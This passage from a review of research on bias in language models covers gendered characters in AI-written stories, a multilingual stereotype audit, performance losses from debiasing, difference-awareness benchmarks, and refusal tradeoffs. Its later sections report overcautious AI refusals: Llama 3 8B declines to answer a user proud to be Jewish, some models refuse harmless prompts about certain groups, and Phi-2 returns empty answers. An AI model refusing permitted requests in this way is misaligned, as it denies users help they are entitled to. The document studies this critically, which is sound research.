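A model can also avoid choosing a gender, which has its own side effects. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Olmo 3. The models continued a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a shop. Across 23,800 responses, 57% of the animals had no gender or were gender-neutral, 41% were male and 2% were female.

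About 95% of the animals given a gender were male. People showed the same tendency in an earlier exercise with about 1,300 participants, in which every kind of animal was more likely to be male. Neither the models nor the people had any information about the animals' gender. The models differed mainly in how often they stayed neutral. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals male, whereas Olmo 3 made 12% male and left 85% neutral.

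Olmo 3 leaned towards women in the narratives about workers, but only about 3% of the animals in its stories were female, and males outnumbered females by roughly four to one. Its post-training therefore can't simply have made female words more likely everywhere. One important difference is that the prompts about workers asked the model to fill in a gender, while the animal stories let it call an animal "it".

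Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suspects that developers use neutral wording to avoid gender bias when a character's gender is unspecified. The results fit that idea, but neutral wording doesn't balance the stories in which the model still chooses a gender. A developer who counted only male characters would rate Olmo 3 as the fairest of the six models, even though its stories contain hardly any female characters.

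### StereoTales: 23 models in ten languages

*StereoTales*, the largest of these audits, looks at many characteristics together. Six of its seven authors work at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) describes Giskard as a specialist in AI security. The company has a commercial interest in finding problems that standard benchmarks miss. The team published its stories, ratings and code, so other researchers can check the analysis.

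Le Jeune and colleagues gave 23 models a short scenario, such as going to a job interview, and one fact about the main character, such as a religion or an income level. With 79 possible facts, 36 scenarios and ten languages, they collected about 650,000 stories. Three language models then worked out the character's other characteristics from each story. The researchers recorded an association between a given fact a and an invented characteristic b if it was statistically significant and at least doubled the frequency of b:

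$$\text{Lift}(a,b)=\frac{P(b\mid a)}{P(b)}\ge 2$$

If 5% of all characters were Jewish but 12% of the wealthy ones were, for example, the lift would be 2.4.

Then 247 British raters judged whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Each model had between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) harmful associations, and about 200 harmless ones. All 23 models tended to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts. Twelve tended to give Jewish characters jobs in finance, and ten made wealthy characters Jewish unusually often. Larger or more capable models did no better.

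These counts of different stereotypes don't show how often a user would encounter one. A model with 20 stereotypes that appear in most of its stories could be worse than one with 45 that appear occasionally.

The threshold can also hide a common stereotype. If women make up 60% of a model's characters, the lift from "secretary" to "woman" can't exceed 1/0.6, or 1.67, even if every secretary is a woman. Many models seem to shift from mostly male to mostly female characters after post-training, and this shift could push such an association below the threshold, so that it is no longer counted, without changing who gets which job.

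About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, for example, the models tended to describe Latin American immigrants as less educated, while they linked rural life with illiteracy mainly in languages connected with developing countries. Fairness training and tests in English alone could miss many of these associations. The raters were all in the UK and about 90% were White, so they may also have missed stereotypes that readers elsewhere would recognise.

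Le Jeune and colleagues also asked the same 23 models to rate the associations. Their ratings broadly agreed with people's, with a correlation of 0.62. But the models rated stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful than people did, and those about age, education, income and religion as slightly less harmful. The differences were small, at most about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but they matter because education and income were among the characteristics with the most harmful associations. A developer who used such a model to score answers during training would correct these associations least.

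Changing the prompt helped a little. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced harmful associations, but an instruction to write diverse and inclusive characters did not. The latter result resembles the shift in OLMo 3, which wrote about more women but kept the ranking of jobs. Making characters more varied doesn't by itself change which characteristics appear together.

### What outside tests can show about undisclosed training

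An audit of a finished chatbot can show that its answers differ between groups, and repeating the audit can show whether a new version has improved. But it can't identify the cause if the developer keeps the training secret. The lack of female animals in GPT-5.1's stories could come from children's books in the pretraining text, gender-neutral examples in SFT, a reward model that scored "it" higher, or a combination of these. Olmo 3's checkpoints are published, so researchers could give the animal prompts to each one and find the stage at which the gender-neutral characters appeared.

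Le Jeune and colleagues found that a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the 23 models, which came from ten providers. They suggest that similar pretraining data and post-training methods are responsible, which is plausible because most developers draw on the same public web. But the same three language models also extracted the characteristics from every story. If those models tended to label wealthy characters as Jewish when the story didn't say so, the association would appear to come from many chatbots. The team's manual checks in English and French found few invented characteristics, which makes this explanation less likely in those two languages, but it remains possible in the other eight.

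*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can specify fair outcomes for a system with so many uses. It proposes instead to specify what companies that build or deploy a model must do, including disclosure and evaluation. Disclosure would at least let outsiders rule out some explanations for a model's bias, but it does not always reveal the cause. OLMo 3's data and checkpoints are public, yet the cause of its shift towards women is still unknown. Finding it will probably require changing the fine-tuning data and training the model again.

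## What fairness training costs in task performance

Fairness training adjusts the same parameters that a model uses for arithmetic, history and grammar, so it can damage abilities unrelated to social groups. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax. They often also use the term when a model denies real differences between groups, handles minority dialects badly or refuses harmless requests. A model can have one of these problems without the others, and a test for one usually misses the rest.

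### Lost knowledge and broken text

In *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) applied common debiasing methods to three models. The methods included counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) and a dropout method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They also included INLP and Sentence Debiasing, which edit the model's internal representations, and Self-Debiasing and Instructive Debiasing, which rely on instructions to avoid bias.

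The researchers then tested truthfulness on TruthfulQA, summarization on Reddit posts, and knowledge on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options per question. The third column of the table shows the share of scores that decreased, averaged across these three areas.

| Model | Parameters | Scores that fell | MMLU-Pro accuracy before | Change in MMLU-Pro accuracy, in points |
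|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 billion | 55.0% | 10.5% | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 80.6% | 24.6% | −1.8 to +0.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 44.0% | 19.6% | −0.8 to +0.1 |

Korkmaz and colleagues conclude that smaller models lose more. Their evidence is weak, because they tested only three models and the middle-sized one did worst. About half of the scores would fall even if debiasing only moved them up and down at random. GPT-2's 10.5% on MMLU-Pro is about what guessing would achieve, so it had almost no knowledge to lose. Accuracy changed more in some subjects than it did on average. After CDA for gender, Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6.0 points in economics and 5.1 in psychology, but rose by 3.4 in computer science.

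Debiasing did the most damage to free-text generation. Sentence Debiasing for gender raised the share of repetitive GPT-2 continuations from 1.4% to 94.9%. Instructive Debiasing made Phi-2 return an empty response to every prompt in the toxicity test, so its toxicity score was the lowest in the study.

The measures of truthfulness also contradict each other. After CDA for race, Llama 2's answers shared far more wording with the reference answers, which Korkmaz and colleagues count as an improvement. But its truthfulness score from a judge model fell from 80.4 to 39.5, the largest fall in the study. On the same measure, GPT-2's score rose from 35.4 to 56.8 after Sentence Debiasing had made its writing incoherent, perhaps because incoherent text contains few false claims. The largest model was not the most resilient by this measure.

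Their proposed remedy is contrastive learning, which trains a model on good and bad examples together. For each Reddit post, they collected good summaries, including paraphrases made by translating a summary into another language and back. They also generated bad ones with wrong names, toxic wording or text that GPT-2 itself considered improbable. The training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{LM}}+\alpha L_{\text{con}},\qquad L_{\text{con}}=-\frac{w}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\log\frac{\exp(r_i\cdot r_j/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(r_i\cdot r_k/\tau)}$$

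Here $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary language-modelling loss, $r_i$ is the model's representation of the names in summary i, and P is the set of pairs of good summaries. The contrastive term falls as good summaries become more similar to each other than to bad ones. The weight w is 1.5 if a batch contains toxic text and 1 otherwise. The setting τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar summaries.

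With α = 4, the summaries became 15% to 21% less toxic. Faithfulness to the original post, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.118 to 0.136 in GPT-2, from 0.044 to 0.239 in Phi-2 and from 0.040 to 0.325 in Llama 2. CDA for gender cut toxicity by 73% to 85% but lowered faithfulness in all three models.

Part of the gain in faithfulness may come from practice at summarising Reddit posts, which the other methods do not seem to have included. The contrastive term did contribute in GPT-2, where faithfulness was only 0.086 with α = 1. For the two larger models, ordinary fine-tuning on the same summaries would be the right comparison. Korkmaz and colleagues report no MMLU-Pro or TruthfulQA scores for the contrastive models, so contrastive training may not prevent the losses they found on those tests. They also measured toxicity rather than differences between groups.

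Fairness training can make a model less fair in other respects. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four debiasing methods on ten models and found that reducing one type of bias, such as gender, often changed others and sometimes made them worse. It also found that larger models lost less of their general language ability. Testing ten models gives stronger evidence about the effect of size than testing three, but the bias scores come from StereoSet, a flawed benchmark.

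### Differences the model should recognise

The US military draft has applied to men and not to women, so a model that always treats men and women identically will answer some questions about it wrongly. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and finds that 32 reward treating all groups alike. It introduces eight new benchmarks with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them equally in the rest.

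Four of the eight benchmarks test factual knowledge of religion, occupations, US law and asylum, and none of the eight covers medicine. In one legal question, a shop bans headwear, and the model must choose whether the shop may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap or a hijab. The correct answer is the baseball cap, because US employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. The other four benchmarks test value judgments, such as which of two assumptions about people is more harmful, or who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

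Let A be the number of the 1,000 "different" questions on which the model picks the right group, and W the number of "equal" questions on which it wrongly picks a group. The two scores are

$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{A}{1000},\qquad \text{CtxtAware}=\frac{A}{A+W}$$

Suppose a model has A = 600 and W = 300, which gives a DiffAware score of 0.60 and a CtxtAware score of 0.67. If debiasing makes it choose equal treatment more often, so that A drops to 300 and W to 50, DiffAware falls to 0.30 while CtxtAware rises to 0.86. The model now draws fewer wrong distinctions, but it misses 70% of the differences it should recognise.

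Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on BBQ and another standard fairness test, but seldom above 0.75 on the new benchmarks. The researchers then gave three of the larger models four published debiasing prompts, such as an instruction to avoid stereotypes. DiffAware scores fell in nearly every case, most on value judgments. Some models that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither gender was. The asylum questions were the exception, perhaps because the prompts discouraged models from denying asylum to both groups. Prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences raised DiffAware scores but generally lowered CtxtAware scores.

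These results concern prompts, not fine-tuning. Instruction tuning improved both scores in the five models whose base versions Wang and colleagues could test. People can also dispute whether a lower score on the value judgments is a loss of accuracy. One benchmark asks whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts, and counts "no additional effort" as wrong. Unlike a mistake about employment law, that answer would not be an error to people who oppose affirmative action.

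*DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models to judge whether a correct answer to a question would have to distinguish between groups, not to answer the question. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on a stronger model's explanations raised its accuracy on this task from 39.0% to 68.2%. Part of the gain came from learning the required format, because 26.8% of the original model's outputs were counted as wrong for refusing or giving no clear verdict.

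The fine-tuned model's explanations also became more harmful. For example, it correctly judged that a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic as its director of religious education, but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. Pan and colleagues found 435 explanations that had become worse, had the stronger model write safer ones, and trained on those too. This left 119 such cases and an accuracy of 68.8%. The 435 cases came from the test set, so the drop to 119 partly reflects training on the same prompts used to measure it.

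A separate set of 280 open questions about medicine, law, policy and education provides better evidence. The share of answers that handled group differences appropriately rose from 39.8% to 77.5%, and refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0%. Fairness training therefore does not have to make a model ignore real differences between groups. Adding a toxicity penalty to the training loss, the more obvious approach, resulted in accuracy 18 points lower than the full method and slightly more toxic explanations.

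Researchers disagree about why models fail these tests. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can recognise differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. The researchers prompted ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether group differences mattered before answering. This prompt gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

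DiffAware alone can overstate success, because a model can raise its score by distinguishing between groups everywhere. In the first step, Llama 3 8B decided that differences mattered in at least 98.9% of cases on every benchmark, although the correct share was half. Pan and colleagues found that the original Llama 3 also judged that differences mattered in 88.6% of their prompts. The model may therefore lean towards equal treatment when it answers a question directly, but towards difference when asked whether differences matter. On two of the four benchmarks, replacing the first decision with the correct one, or even with the opposite, barely changed the final answers. This casts doubt on the idea that the prompt works by helping models make the right distinction.

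### Text by and about minorities

Several early methods for making language models less toxic also made them worse at continuing text in African-American English and text that mentioned minority groups, as Xu, Pathak and colleagues found in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). The methods relied on toxicity datasets in which dialect features and group names often appeared in text labelled toxic, so they also suppressed harmless text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found similar losses on text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

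Automatic detectors still confuse mentions of a group with attacks on it. When Pan and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model on HateCheck, a set of prompts about hate speech, toxicity scores fell for all seven target groups but hate-speech scores rose. Much of the rise came from prompts the original model had refused to answer. Human reviewers read the few outputs behind the rest of the increase and judged more than 83% of them harmless because they either opposed the hateful claim or only mentioned a group. Training against this detector would have penalised those harmless answers.

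Reward models can cause similar harm. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites a finding that they are about 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language and tend to steer conversations towards the English associated with White Americans. The paper also cites evidence that language models often distort the sentiment of text in the dialect.

Their own experiment found no such loss of quality. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete Wikipedia sentences, with the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singaporean English. Answers to the dialect instructions were slightly closer to the original text than answers to the standard English ones. But only the instruction was in dialect, and the researchers used one fixed wording for each dialect, written with a language model's help. The test doesn't show whether either model can continue a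 story in African American English, which is closer to what the 2021 studies measured. Repeating those studies on a current model before and after post-training would give a clearer answer.

### Needless refusals and the Pareto frontier

A model can avoid almost any biased statement by refusing to answer. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave harmful answers to toxic ones. In one case, Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people.

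A user's identity can also affect refusals. In the experiment by Haq and Saldías, refusals increased when users said they were Black. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that telling a model to adopt a persona with a certain race, gender or religion changed how often it refused harmless tasks, although the choice of model mattered most. Newer models generally refused less than older ones from the same family, but newer Gemma models refused more.

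These refusals come from safety training as a whole, so they don't isolate the effect of fairness training, but they illustrate a useful way to compare models on two measures at once. The table gives three models' results on OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that sound risky and some toxic ones.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful answers to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
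| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |

A plot of refusals against harmful answers shows each model as a point. The Pareto frontier consists of the models for which no other model does better on one measure and at least as well on the other. Llama 3 is not on the frontier because Qwen2.5 does better on both measures. The frontier consists of DeepSeek-R1, which refuses least, and Qwen2.5, which gives the fewest harmful answers.

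Along the frontier, improving one measure worsens the other. Qwen2.5 needlessly refuses about half a percentage point more often than DeepSeek-R1 but gives harmful answers 29.6 points less often. Most developers would accept that trade-off, but being on the frontier does not determine which of the two models is better. For a model off the frontier, such as Llama 3, no trade-off is necessary, because another model does better on both measures.

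The frontier depends on which models are compared. In the audit's full results, Qwen2.5 32B refused 0.17% of harmless prompts and gave no harmful answers, while Mistral 7B refused 0.04% and gave harmful answers 13.79% of the time. Adding these two models removes Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek-R1 7B from the frontier.

Small differences can also decide which models stay. Qwen2.5 7B's lead over Llama 3 on harmful answers is roughly one answer in 650, which is well within chance, but its lead on refusals is far too large to be chance. Two language models judged the answers, and their ratings of the 21 models correlated at 0.990 for refusals but only 0.356 for harmful answers. The points' vertical positions, which show harmful answers, are therefore much less certain than their horizontal positions, which show refusals.

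Across all the models, refusals and harmful answers had a correlation of only −0.03, and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that safety has two separate dimensions. The correlation does show that a high refusal rate doesn't indicate a safe model, but it compares models that differ in many other ways, so a single model may still face a strict trade-off. To find out, a developer has to train the same model several times with different settings and plot the results. Choi and colleagues describe a trade-off frontier of this kind for FARO's tolerances, and *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) proposes a way to train models at chosen points on such a frontier.

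### Why some studies find almost no loss

Many researchers report debiasing models with little or no loss in task performance. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports substantially less stereotyping, with language-modelling scores changing by only 0.2 to 1.42 points. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) adapted methods that reduce prejudice in people, and combined fine-tuning with a step in which the model revises its answer. They report average bias as low as 2% with 90% accuracy on reasoning tests, which indicates a small loss only if the model scored about the same before debiasing.

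A fairness method that changes a model's output only slightly will have little effect on task performance. In the tests by Korkmaz and colleagues, Self-Debiasing changed neither Llama 2's multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA nor the toxicity of its summaries. In Huang and colleagues' news model, stronger penalties usually reduced bias further but produced fewer relevant continuations. The performance losses from two methods are therefore comparable only if the methods reduce bias by about the same amount.

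Fine-tuning on a small, narrow dataset can leave most of a model's abilities intact. PALMS used 80 answers and hardly changed the largest model's accuracy on most tests. But narrow training can also teach a model a crude shortcut, such as ignoring a person's occupation. Including ordinary text can help limit the damage. Meng and colleagues penalized changes in Llama-7B's behaviour on such text, which avoided most of the loss on MMLU.

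**How training changes the parameters.** Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method in *DART*, leaves each original matrix of parameters W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

In LoRA, the rank r limits how complex the change to a weight matrix can be, and α sets the scale of the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This limit does not make the change safe, since the explanations in *DART* became more harmful even with LoRA.

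Other small interventions have had mixed results. *BiasGym* (2025) found no loss on MMLU from steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, but an average loss of 3% from switching off attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another. In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), strengthening a few neurons preserved reasoning, while a fine-tuning method noticeably weakened it. Two methods that edit a finished model's parameters also lowered general ability, BiasEdit in the Bias Unlearning study and Task Vector in *BiasFreeBench* (2025).

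The training objective also affects how much task performance changes. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Supervised fine-tuning against bias did not reduce two of these models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Another training method, dOPSD, lowered the scores in every case.

**Model size.** Larger models can probably be changed with less loss of performance, as the ten-model comparison suggests, but size alone does not prevent that loss. In Shrestha and Srinivasan's experiments, BERT-large lost more of its ability to predict text than the two smaller BERT models did, while the much larger Llama models lost little. The Llama models also differ from BERT in design and training, so size may not explain their smaller loss. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with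 at most 14 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how much performance the leading chatbots of 2026 lose from fairness training.

Each measure of task performance can miss losses that another would detect, so a result on one can't substitute for a result on another. The language-modelling score in StereoSet, for example, checks only whether a model prefers a sensible sentence to a meaningless one. MMLU requires a choice between fixed answers, so it can't detect evasive writing. FARO's nearly unchanged accuracy comes from BBQ questions, the small loss from early stopping comes from a test of predicting a word in a passage, and LIDAO's loss of fluency comes from another model's perplexity.

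The same answer can count as a success on one test and a failure on another. In *BiasFreeBench*, a method that rewarded helpfulness while limiting harmfulness often did worse on bias, apparently because the reward made the model more decisive and less likely to answer "unknown". That is the correct answer to BBQ's ambiguous questions, but it may be useless to someone who asks which of two groups has a higher risk of a disease.
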